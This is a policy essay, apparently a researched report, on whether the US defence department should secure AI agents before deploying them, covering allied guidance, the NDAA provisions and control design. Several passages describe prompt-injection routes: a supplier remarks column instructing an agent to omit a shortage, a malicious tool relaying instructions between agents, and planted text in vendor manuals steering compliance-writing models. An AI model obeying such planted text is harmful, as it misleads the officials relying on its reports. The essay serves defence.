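In both cases the developer found the incident by searching its own records, and then told the victim. A foreign intelligence service that sent an AI agent into a government website would not tell the victim. The Australian government is investigating why its systems failed to detect the Medicare breach, which might still be unknown if OpenAI had not reported it. The public record therefore probably under-represents intrusions by hostile agents compared with accidents by companies that check and disclose.

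Reporting is another weak point. Triner told WIRED that an incident like the one on NIPRNet would have to be reported, but that contractors can fear losing contracts if they disclose a breach. Accenture holds nearly $605 million in contracts with the Department of Defense. Any company with contracts that large has a motive to decide that an incident does not have to be reported, whether or not Accenture did so. The White House announced in October that it now requires AI companies to notify parties affected by incidents involving their models. This should bring more accidents to light, but it will not help with misuse by contractors or attacks by adversaries.

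Other pressures make the record look worse than the reality. Security researchers publish flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, such as EchoLeak, partly because finding them is their job. News coverage does not always distinguish a demonstration from a theft. Counting each published flaw as an incident would greatly overestimate the damage AI tools have done.

Many incidents may go unseen, so the lack of confirmed thefts is less reassuring than it sounds. Staff ran agents on GenAI.mil 1.1 million times in the first five weeks, and no adversary is publicly known to have stolen data through one of those runs. When something has happened zero times in n trials, a common rule of thumb puts the true rate below 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is about one in 370,000. That limit holds only if every theft would have become public. If only one in a hundred did, the limit would be about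 one in 3,700, allowing for as many as 300 thefts among those runs. There is no reason to think the number is anywhere near that high, but the public record could not rule it out.

Outsiders can see almost nothing of what happens on the classified networks. The department will not discuss the status even of NIPRNet, and it would very probably classify the details of a breach on SIPRNet or JWICS. The public's information tends to come from unnamed officials, as it did with the Mythos test. Officials who decide whether to put more AI on those networks may have seen incidents that would settle much of this argument, in either direction.

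## Whether security must come before deployment

The public record reveals little about attacks on classified networks, so people who want security to come first rely on reasoning as well as on incidents. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI tools widen a network's attack surface.
2. Adversaries can exploit the routes that the tools add.
3. Losses on defence and intelligence networks are grave and often irreversible.
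4. Protection is hard to add once a tool is in use.
5. Agencies should therefore secure AI tools before deploying them.

### Testing the premises

A new tool adds points of entry, but it may also replace something less secure. An officer with access to GenAI.mil has less reason to paste a spreadsheet into a public chatbot, and an agent that finds old software flaws can help close other routes of attack. The total attack surface could therefore shrink, but only if old routes close. The department kept email, shared folders and web browsers when it launched GenAI.mil.

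In *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, Cody (2026) argues that users are part of the problem. Cody cites research in which people disclosed more to conversational programs than to other people or to questionnaires, and expects staff who chat with an AI all day to grow careless about what they tell it. This is plausible, but Cody has no data on GenAI.mil's users. The article's main example, in which players of the video game War Thunder posted restricted documents on its forum to win arguments about weapons, did not involve AI.

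On the second premise, contestants have made every model they attacked misbehave, but no adversary is publicly known to have stolen data through GenAI.mil. A spy may find it easier to steal a password. But the reward for attacking AI tools grows as more people use them. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) said in June that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in GenAI.mil's first six months. An adversary who finds a text that makes one agent misbehave could try it on many others.

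The third premise is easiest to accept for secrets that stay valuable. An agency can change a stolen password, but it can't undo the exposure of an informant's name to a foreign intelligence service. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the department, had proposed skipping all compliance work before authorization. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of how the US government authorizes software, objects that no financial penalty can undo a leak from a system that nobody assessed.

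Many military secrets lose their value quickly. A convoy's route matters much less once the convoy has arrived. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software had caused civilian deaths while fixes for known faults sat "on the shelf" awaiting authorization. This is one person's belief, and Carroll does not say that the software used AI. But if the officer was right, lives can be at risk whether software is deployed or delayed, so the gravity of a leak does not by itself settle whether security must come first.

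Older military systems provide good evidence for the fourth premise. Carroll cites a 2021 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Three of the five weapons programmes it examined had signed contracts without specific cyber security requirements. Carroll explains that when such requirements emerge late, officials have to change the contract, the schedule slips, and money goes to compliance instead of features.

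Commercial AI can be much easier to repair than a weapon, as Microsoft found when it fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, add that models change so often that the version a reviewer examined may be obsolete before it is approved. Waiting for a finished model would therefore delay deployment indefinitely.

The parts around the model are harder to repair, because it is difficult to take access away from staff who have come to depend on it, or to remove a secret report from a model trained on it. The fourth premise is therefore a fairly weak reason to delay a particular model, but a strong reason to settle permissions, data access and training plans before launch.

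Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if waiting does less harm than it prevents, which the Pentagon's leaders deny.

### The allied guidance

The best official statement of the security-first position is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published jointly by six cyber security agencies. They are the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US agencies CISA and NSA, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and encouraged organisations in the defence sector to adopt its recommendations.

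The agencies sort the risks of agents into five families:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, so a single compromise does more damage.
- Design and configuration: the system is insecure from the start, for example because it checks permissions only once.
- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an adversary manipulates it.
- Structure: faults spread through the connections between agents, tools and data.
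- Accountability: nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an outcome.

Structural risk is the least familiar of these. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, a small flaw makes a group of agents keep revising their plans and handing vague tasks to one another until the system runs short of computing power. Some agents fail and produce made-up results, which other agents treat as correct. One agent then selects a malicious tool, which passes harmful instructions to another agent and gains access to sensitive documents. A tester who checked each agent separately could miss this danger.

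The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all before giving it to an agent.

An appendix lists cyber security prerequisites for agents, including strong authentication, minimal permissions, credentials that expire when a job ends, an isolated environment, checks on outside suppliers and a tested plan for responding to incidents. Almost all of this is good practice for any software, and an agency could do it without any progress against prompt injection. A much more demanding requirement is that the owner should use only components that it "fully understands". Read literally, this would rule out every large language model, since even their developers can't fully explain how they work.

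The agencies conclude that governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight are "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". Until standards mature, they want organisations to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency. But they concede that gaps in current testing methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. Organisations therefore can't wait for proof that an agent is safe, and the agencies don't ask them to. The guidance recommends starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and expanding from there.

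### The case for speed

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, took the opposite view in a memo he signed on 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define it, and may not have had cyber security in mind. He was more direct about official reviews, ordering the department to eliminate "blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs), test and evaluation" and other activities. This could mean removing the authorizations or removing whatever delays them. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a law paper on the memo, takes the authorizations to be the blockers. But Hegseth also asked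 for offices to accept one another's authorizations quickly, which suggests he wanted faster approvals rather than an end to them.

Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board to clear the obstacles, under Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer. It meets monthly and can waive any "non-statutory" requirement, meaning one that Congress has not written into law. The law paper argues that this turns governance from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate. There appears to be no public list of the board's waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether the requirements it has waived were useful protections or just pointless paperwork.

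Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the board has no authority to waive the binding requirements on AI cyber security in the defence authorization act for 2026. But Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed the act's deadlines for setting up a testing environment, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI.

Hegseth also wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for buying them. Kane and Chaudhry estimate that a single authorization takes 12 to 18 months. The department can meet the 30-day target only if it reuses earlier approvals, greatly speeds up the process or waives parts of it.

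The strategy does make some provision for security. One of its seven priority projects is a guide to "rapid and secure" deployment of agents. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in a speech the same month that the department's AI must be "employed securely". In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects contractors to still face strict cyber security standards.

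The monthly progress reports that Hegseth ordered cover speed and impact, especially speed. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the department measures success by how fast it adopts AI, not by reliability or performance. This criticism is partly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of how much AI helps with missions. But he ordered no measure of security, so an official who skips a precaution may look better in the monthly report than one who takes it.

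The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy, which calls for AI agents on warships and with Marine units, even when communications are jammed. In June President Trump ordered national security agencies to make frontier models widely available "without delay", in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum also made "assurance" one of the policy's four pillars and gave officials 120 days, until early October, to write baseline AI security practices.

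Kane and Chaudhry criticise Trump for not naming an office to carry out this assurance or funding it. The memo does assign the security practices and testing methods to particular officials, including the director of the NSA, but writing a test is much less work than running it on every new model. The department's independent testing office lost about half its staff in May 2025. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers were worth removing, but they argue that the board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem".

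### Why delay may also be dangerous

Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, told a conference that the military could no longer take five to ten years to adopt something new. According to Breaking Defense's summary, Mapes argued that avoiding risks would leave the military in danger of falling behind adversaries. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that waiting is safe. It does not show that any particular precaution is too slow, since a two-week delay would hardly affect a competition lasting years.

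Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, argued in October that hostile users will have AI whatever rules the United States makes for itself, so defenders need "the same technology" to stay ahead. MeriTalk also quotes Pugh warning against holding back "because of potential fears". The speed of the 2025 espionage campaign supports Pugh's argument, because a human team would struggle to match it.

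Pugh's argument is strongest for tools that find flaws or intruders. It is much weaker for an agent that writes after-action reports, because that agent does nothing to stop a hacker. Defenders can also do some of the work without giving an agent wide access to a live network, for example by having it search a copy of their software for flaws. Adversaries with better AI make defensive agents more urgent, but they can also use that AI to attack the agents, which makes securing them more important.

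A different objection is that the existing process delays software without making it secure. Carroll describes the main causes:

- The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, each responsible for different systems, and their procedures and paperwork differ.
- They choose from a federal catalogue of over 1,000 possible security requirements, and seldom write down which ones they care about.
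- They are answerable for breaches but not for delays, so they have every reason to ask for more.
- Programmes respond by looking for whichever official seems least demanding.

Carroll calls the result of the present process "compliance theater". One security firm found that its 20 projects took up to 36 months, but Carroll found no reliable government figures on how long the process takes. If Carroll's description is accurate, defending the process does little to protect security. Replacing officials who worry only about breaches with officials who worry only about speed would also be a mistake.

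Kane and Chaudhry propose giving fast-changing models provisional security approval and monitoring them continuously, with a separate, strict test of whether each model does its job. Separating security from performance is sensible for ordinary software but harder for an agent, because an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email is both doing its job badly and endangering the network. Kane and Chaudhry partly allow for this by including prompt injection in the tests to be repeated for each new version.

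### Advice and practice

The allied agencies' advice conflicts with much of what the US military is doing. On 1 May, the day after the NSA released the guidance, the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight AI suppliers for classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) notes that the Pentagon gave no starting dates, and the announcement covered AI in general, not only agents. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the NSA's director set up the task force that is to bring commercial models to the most highly classified networks.

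Agents were already handling sensitive data. In its notice launching Agent Designer in March, the department suggested that analysts use their new agents to turn images containing controlled unclassified information into memos. Drafting a memo for a human to check may be low-risk, but it doesn't meet the advice's "non-sensitive" condition, because controlled unclassified information is sensitive by definition.

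Army Cyber Command's use of agents is further from the guidance. Eubank, its commander, said in October that the command is applying the agents to missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network". None of these is obviously low-risk. But the command checks all the agents' work and loosens supervision gradually, which is close to what the agencies recommend.

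Taken literally, the advice would leave an intelligence agency with little to use agents for, because most of what it handles is sensitive. But the agencies that gave it were also writing for industry and civilian government, and they recommend controls for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never to take such actions. The advice most likely means that an organisation should begin with low-risk work. A department whose staff built over 100,000 agents in five weeks, with controlled information available from the start, did not follow the advice even in this weaker sense.

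### Who gains from each answer

Companies that sell security products profit if agencies must buy protection before they can use AI. Cathedral sells such products, as do several of the experts who have warned journalists about leaks from military AI. AI suppliers have the opposite interest. Inkstick mentions a ten-year, $5.6 billion Army contract with the software company Salesforce for AI-enabled systems.

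Either side may still be right. A reader can discount a vendor's estimate of the danger and still check the mechanism it describes, as other researchers did with EchoLeak. A warning is easier to trust when the vendor recommends removing an agent's unneeded permissions than when it recommends buying a subscription, because removing permissions costs little and earns an outside company almost nothing. The six allied agencies have no product to sell, though they may worry more about being blamed for a breach than for a delay.

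### Three meanings of "precondition"

People who agree that security is a precondition for using AI may want very different things:

- No use until secure: the agency keeps the tool off its network until someone has shown that it is safe.
- No use without named controls: the agency lists specific protections, and the tool can start work once they are in place.
- Access that grows with assurance: the tool starts with little access and gains more as tests and monitoring justify it.

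Requiring language models to be secure before use comes close to banning them. David C warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and the allied agencies doubt that anyone can reliably validate an agent. A ban may still be right where a single failure would be intolerable. Carroll generally wants faster approval but would permanently exclude nuclear command systems from an experiment in which AI agents share security assessments.

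Named controls are easier to apply because an inspector can check whether an agent's credentials expire or whether a human must approve its payments. An authorization to operate is already supposed to work this way. But officials may keep adding controls until the list becomes another catalogue of 1,000 items, and a system can satisfy every item and still be easy to attack. Carroll proposes that authorizing officials publish a short list of the controls that matter most. A published list would also make it harder for a waiver board to remove an important control unnoticed.

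Expanding an AI tool's access in stages lets an agency benefit from it early, while a mistake can do only limited harm. An agent might begin by answering questions about published manuals, then read controlled documents, and later propose changes to a system for a human to approve. But a good record at one stage may not show that the agent is safe for the next. An agent that reads only published manuals may go a year without being attacked because attackers have little to gain from it. Before each expansion, testers would have to attack the agent as though it already had the new access, and someone would need the authority to withdraw access.

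The 30-day target for new models creates a further problem for this approach. If a new model is given all the access its predecessor had built up, that access is based on the older model's record. The new model may also be easier to attack than the old one, as Mistral's was in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

Few security specialists are asking for "no use until secure", though much of the public dispute treats it as the alternative to the Pentagon's strategy. Eubank already describes something like access that grows over time, and the allied agencies recommend this with named controls. The real disagreement is narrower and concerns whether some controls should be outside the authority of the Barrier Removal Board, and whether a new model should have to pass new security tests before it gets the old one's access.

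### What a delay is worth

Suppose, in invented units, that each month of using a tool brings 10 units of benefit and that a serious breach would do 1,000 units of harm. A three-month delay gives up 30 units of benefit, so it is worthwhile only if the security work done in that time cuts the chance of the breach by more than 3 percentage points (30 ÷ 1,000 = 0.03).

Cutting the chance from 10% to 6% would reduce the expected loss by 40, so the delay would be worthwhile, but cutting it from 4% to 2% would reduce the loss by only 20, and the agency would do better to start at once. If the chance started below 3%, no three-month delay would be worthwhile, even if the security work removed the risk entirely. On the same figures, an 18-month authorization would have to cut the chance by more than 18 percentage points to be worthwhile.

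In practice the first precautions often achieve the most, so the length of the delay matters as well. Suppose that successive months of work bring the chance of a breach down from 10% to 5%, then 3.5%, then 3%:

| Months of delay | Chance of breach | Expected loss | Use given up | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| 3 | 3% | 30 | 30 | 60 |

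Two months is the best choice here. Both starting immediately and waiting for the last improvement cost more.

Whether to delay deployment for security depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If each month of use brings 10 units of benefit and a breach would do 10,000 units of harm, a three-month delay is justified if it cuts the chance of a breach by more than 0.3 percentage points. If the country is at war, and each month of use brings 100 units of benefit while a breach would do 1,000 units of harm, the delay has to cut that chance by more than 30 points. The reduction is the hardest number to estimate, because no one has published how often adversaries attack these tools or how often they succeed.

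The calculation also treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 10. An agency might reasonably accept a certain loss of more than 10 to avoid a disaster it could never reverse, such as the exposure of a network of informants. The people who bear the loss may also not be those who benefit. An informant gains nothing from an analyst's faster report, and an ally whose intelligence leaks had no say in when the agency started using the tool.

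Some of the factors left out favour starting sooner. Staff who can't use an approved tool may turn to a public one, so a leak is possible even during the delay. Limited use can reveal faults that laboratory tests missed. There are also usually options between full access and none. If a restricted version of the tool is worth 6 a month, delaying the full version for three months gives up only 12, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a breach by more than 1.2 percentage points.

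These calculations all assume that somebody is making the tool safer during the delay. Carroll mentions a defence technology programme that faced a backlog of more than a year with the official who had to approve it. A year in that queue would lose 120 units of use without reducing the chance of a breach.

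## Controls and rules that would meet the condition

The most dependable controls to add during a delay are ordinary software outside the model, because this software still blocks forbidden requests after an attacker has manipulated the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend some form of each control described here.

### One agent before and after

In a hypothetical example, an officer at a supply depot builds an agent to draft a weekly report on spare parts. The agent runs on an unclassified network, and the officer gives it their own login to save time. A security team then rebuilds the agent.

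| Control | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The officer's login | Its own entry in a register of agents |
| Access | The officer's mailbox, a shared drive, the web and the whole supply system | Read-only access to three stock tables and a folder of templates |
| Credentials | A password that lasts a year | A key that expires after 30 minutes |
| Permission checks | Once, at start-up | At every request |
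| Isolation | Shares a server with twelve other agents | Runs in a sealed environment |
| Tools | Any that the officer adds | Two, each fixed at a reviewed version |
| Outgoing traffic | Any web address | The stock database and a drafts folder |
| Human approval | None | The officer checks and sends each report |
| Logs | In a folder the agent can edit | On a separate server the agent cannot change |

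Before the rebuild, the agent read text from five sources: the officer's requests, email, shared documents, web pages and supply records. It could reply, send email, edit files, open web addresses and change orders, which made 25 paths from a source to an action. The rebuilt agent reads requests, stock tables and templates, and can only save a draft, so it has three paths.

If an agent has its own identity, investigators can tell its actions from the officer's, and an administrator can shut it down without locking the officer out. The network can also refuse any agent that is not in the register. This check might not have stopped the contractor's Claude agent that WIRED reported was on NIPRNet, because an agent that logs in with a person's details looks like that person to the network.

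A thief who copies a password that lasts a year can use it for about six months on average, if the theft happens at a random moment. With a key that expires after 30 minutes, the average is 15 minutes, which still allows 4,500 requests at five a second. Least privilege limits what those requests can obtain. Checking permission at every request lets an administrator cut the thief off immediately, and it catches permissions that should have ended when someone changed jobs. None of these controls helps if an attacker gets the agent to use a valid key for something it is allowed to do.

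Isolation keeps a hijacked agent away from the other twelve agents. An approved list of tools, each fixed at a reviewed version, prevents a tool's owner from changing it after the review, but a malicious tool that passed review would stay on the list. Limits on outgoing traffic target the last step of a theft, when stolen text is sent out. They work best when few destinations are approved, since any of them could be used to receive the text.

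Human approval is most useful for actions that are hard to undo, such as ordering parts or deleting records. The agencies advise that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Reviewing one report a week takes the officer little time, but a well-written page of plausible figures is easy to approve without checking.

Logs don't prevent attacks by themselves, but they help investigators afterwards if they record what the agent read as well as what it did, and if the agent can't alter them. The agencies warn that agents' logs are often so long and repetitive that it is hard to find anything useful in them.

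One attack would get past all nine controls. If the stock tables have a remarks column that suppliers fill in, a supplier could use it to instruct AI systems to leave a certain shortage out of any report. The controls would not stop the agent from following that instruction, because the agent is allowed to read the tables and save a draft. The team could remove the column, or have ordinary software calculate the shortages and put the figures in the report, so that the agent writes only the surrounding text. Using software this way is easy when the report takes the same form every week.

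After the rebuild, the agent can no longer look up a late delivery on a supplier's website or answer a colleague's email, though the officer may have built it partly for those jobs. If the depot could adopt only two of the controls, limits on the agent's access and on its outgoing traffic would be good choices, because neither depends on anyone noticing an attack.

### Approving a system that keeps changing

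An authority to operate (ATO) suits a system that changes little after assessors examine it. A payroll server might run for years with only small changes. An agent can change when its supplier replaces the model, a tool's owner issues an update, the officer adds a data source or the agent saves something to memory.

If a supplier releases a new model every two months, nine will come out during an 18-month review, so reviewing each one as a new system is impractical. But if the changes are ignored, the system in use will no longer be the one an official approved.

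One solution is to approve the agent's limits separately from its model. For the rebuilt logistics agent, the ATO would list what it can read, where it can write and which addresses it can contact. Software outside the model enforces those limits, so a new model can't widen them. Testers would still need to attack each new model, because one that is easier to mislead would produce more false reports within the same limits. Much of that testing can be automated. This kind of approval would suit the original agent poorly, since it could do almost anything the officer could.

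Congress has tried to speed up approvals. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that section 1521 of the annual defence law requires mandatory timelines for authorizing officials who review cloud-hosted systems. The timelines should shorten the wait for approval, but they don't address systems that change afterwards, and an official who is short of time may approve a system without examining it closely.

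The AI agents the department is piloting for ATO paperwork may save more time. Edwards quotes Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, on the "massive pages of documents" that people now have to type every time. An agent could also update the documents whenever the system changes, which people seldom have time to do.

A language model can write a convincing description of a control that nobody installed. An agent writing compliance documents would also have to read manuals from suppliers, who want their products approved and so have a motive to plant text that influences it. *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, a 2026 study of AI-written compliance documents, found that planted text could steer the models that write them. If officials use AI to review the documents, the same text might also mislead the reviewing model.

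Automated tests of a control are more trustworthy than automated descriptions of it. For example, a simple program could try each night to reach a forbidden address from inside the logistics agent's environment and record whether the network blocked the connection. This would provide evidence about the system as it is that night, without involving a language model.

### Military testing

Little is public about how well the department's AI tools withstand attack. DARPA, its research agency, began a programme called SABER in 2025 to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems as an enemy would. The programme does not appear to have published any results.

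In January 2025 the department released some results from its crowdsourced pilots, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. That total is a poor measure of security, because it combines biased answers with exploitable flaws and was released without the number of attempts. The pilots also did not test agents.

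A newer project, Mystic Depot, would be more useful if it works, because it could make retesting every new model practical. In March 2026 the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a system that could test any supplier's model against the government's own benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, the system should support adversarial tests and tests of agents, and the benchmarks should be hard to game and cover unclassified, secret and top-secret work. Mystic Depot also appears to have no public results.

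Such tests also need staff. Section 1507 of the defence law bars the defence secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams, which attack the department's own systems to find weaknesses, without first giving Congress a certification. But the department's Responsible AI Division, whose job includes assessment, testing and monitoring, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which covers an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), adds that officials did not expect to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The audit covered responsible AI in general, not cyber security, so it is only indirect evidence about testing for attacks.

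GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* also records that the department reported 378 AI use cases in February, far fewer than the number of agents its staff had built on GenAI.mil by April. A use case is a type of task, so one might cover thousands of agents, but an office that counts use cases probably isn't reviewing each agent.

### What Congress ordered

Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deals with the Defense Department's own AI security. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The department had 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a cyber security policy for AI that covers prompt injection, data leakage and supply-chain attacks. It also had to report to Congress by 31 August on gaps in its defences and on the use of unauthorized AI software. Public sources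 do not show whether the department met either deadline.

Section 1513 requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make contractors follow it. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the most capable systems should get the strictest protection, but the department must also weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suggest that Congress may have to push for a rigorous comparison, because Hegseth has said he prefers speed.

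The department was due to give Congress a progress update on section 1513 by 16 June. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* notes that the date has passed, but it is not publicly clear whether the update arrived. The framework has no deadline, as Ferraro (2026) points out in *CMMC For AI?*. An earlier security scheme for contractors began with a provision in the defence law for 2020 and took effect only in late 2025.

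Section 1533 requires a team to assess the department's AI models. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the team was due by 1 June 2026, its assessment framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the department must assess all major AI systems by 1 January 2028. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed the first deadline. A committee on advanced AI had a similar deadline. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of the committee by 30 June, but noted that the department did not have to announce it.

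Even on schedule, these assessments could come too late for many tools. By January 2028, GenAI.mil will be just over two years old, and its models will have changed many times. The legal definition of a major system also covers only those used by at least 500 people in the department each year. A chatbot that drafts memos for thousands of clerks could qualify, but an agent that twenty specialists use to change settings across a network would not. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the department will assess such systems.

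The firmest of these rules, Section 1532, bans the department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek or from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban also covers contractors, according to Geltzer (2025) in *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity*. The defence secretary can grant waivers for research, testing and some national security work. Cyber Command has said it is willing to consider models from any country, but it would need a waiver to use a banned one. The ban is easier to apply than a security standard, but it does not address how well an American model resists attack.

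For the intelligence agencies, section 6603 calls for testing standards for publicly available models in classified environments.

### Who checks the contractors

Congress told the department to build the section 1513 framework onto existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks how contractors protect controlled unclassified information and other sensitive defence data. From 10 November 2026, its second phase would have required certification for many contracts that until then needed only a self-assessment.

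On 13 July the department suspended that phase. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that officials blamed high costs and paperwork, which they said were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors must still protect the data and assess themselves, and the government carries out some assessments. In September contracting officers were told in a memo to remove requirements for outside assessments.

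The complaint about cost is serious. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* quotes the head of a five-person company who was told that preparing for an assessment, paying the assessor and fixing any problems would cost just under $200,000. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wants certification to depend less on checks at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That would suit AI, which changes too fast for occasional inspections. But for now the department has removed the outside check without replacing it with continuous monitoring.

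A contractor that misreports its security can face legal action later. On 3 November two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had claimed payment while knowing they did not meet cyber security requirements. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) explains that the government did not have to allege a breach. The threat of such a case gives contractors good reason to assess themselves honestly. But the remedy is slow. The alleged failures began in 2018 and ended in October 2024, two years before the settlement.

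### The memorandum, the bill and the contract clause

In NSPM-11, the June memorandum, President Trump ordered defence and intelligence officials to produce baseline AI security practices and standard methods for testing AI by 3 October. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the White House will review the methods before publication "where appropriate". The methods may therefore exist without being public, and no public source confirms that the officials met the deadline.

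The memorandum also calls for contract terms to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the government relies on. These terms are more relevant to the dispute with Anthropic than to prompt injection, because a supplier could meet them in full and still sell an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has gone further with suppliers. Its new contract clause took effect on 19 October. It applies when the government buys a language model system through GSA and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists the main duties:

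- The supplier must report an incident affecting government data within 72 hours and send daily updates until it is resolved.
- It must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model.
- It may not use government data to train models for other customers without permission.
- It must delete the data when the contract ends, including any model weights tuned on it.

The notice period would give a customer time to retest an agent before its model changed, but it would also make it harder to meet Hegseth's target of using new models within 30 days of their release. A supplier that gave notice on release day could only just satisfy both.

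The clause has clear limits. It covers GSA's purchases, so it would apply to the armed forces only when they buy through GSA, and it exempts products in which the language model is incidental. A contractor can rely on subcontractors' own attestations that they can protect the data. Most of the clause concerns data, and much less of it covers what an agent may do.

The Department of Defense issued its own mandatory AI contract templates on 20 October. They enforce political neutrality and truthfulness, not security (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, 2026).

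A Senate bill, S. 5601, would impose reporting duties on companies that have at least $100 million in AI contracts with the department and either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has spent that much. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that these companies would have to describe their protections against insiders, theft and tampering, recertify every 90 days, and report acute national security risks within 72 hours. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee in September and was still there in October. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it, alone or as part of another bill. Drafts of next year's defence act include separate provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department.

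A White House task force is considering whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to audit against. The commitments cover only four of the eight companies supplying AI for the department's classified networks, leaving out Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection.

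### The British alternative, and what binds today

Britain's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. It separates the duties of a system's developers from those of its operators, and ETSI, a European standards body, has based a standard on it. The code is voluntary, so by itself it does not bind the British armed forces or their suppliers, but it is finished and a buyer could already write it into a contract. Section 1513 will be compulsory for American contractors only after the department has written the framework.

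| Rule | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | The department | Policy and report overdue or not public | Congress |
| Section 1513 | AI contractors, eventually | No deadline for the framework | Not settled |
| Section 1532 | The department and its contractors | In force, with waivers | The department |
| Section 1533 | The department | Team reportedly late; assessments due by 2028 | The department, which briefs Congress |
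| NSPM-11 | Defence and intelligence agencies | October deadlines passed; results not public | The White House |
| S. 5601 | Nobody yet | In committee when last reported | The department, which would inform Congress |
| GSA clause | Suppliers of language models through GSA | In force | Contracting officers, largely from suppliers' reports |
| Auditor commitments | Six companies, voluntarily | Due by 31 December | Auditors the companies hire |
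| British code | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | Published | Whoever the buyer appoints |

Suppliers to the department are therefore bound today mainly by the ban on certain foreign AI, older duties to protect defence data, and the requirements of their own contracts and ATOs. The department has more duties than its suppliers, but if it misses a deadline, it usually faces questions from a congressional committee. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive what Congress wrote into law, but much of the law only tells the department to write rules, and there is little to enforce until it does.

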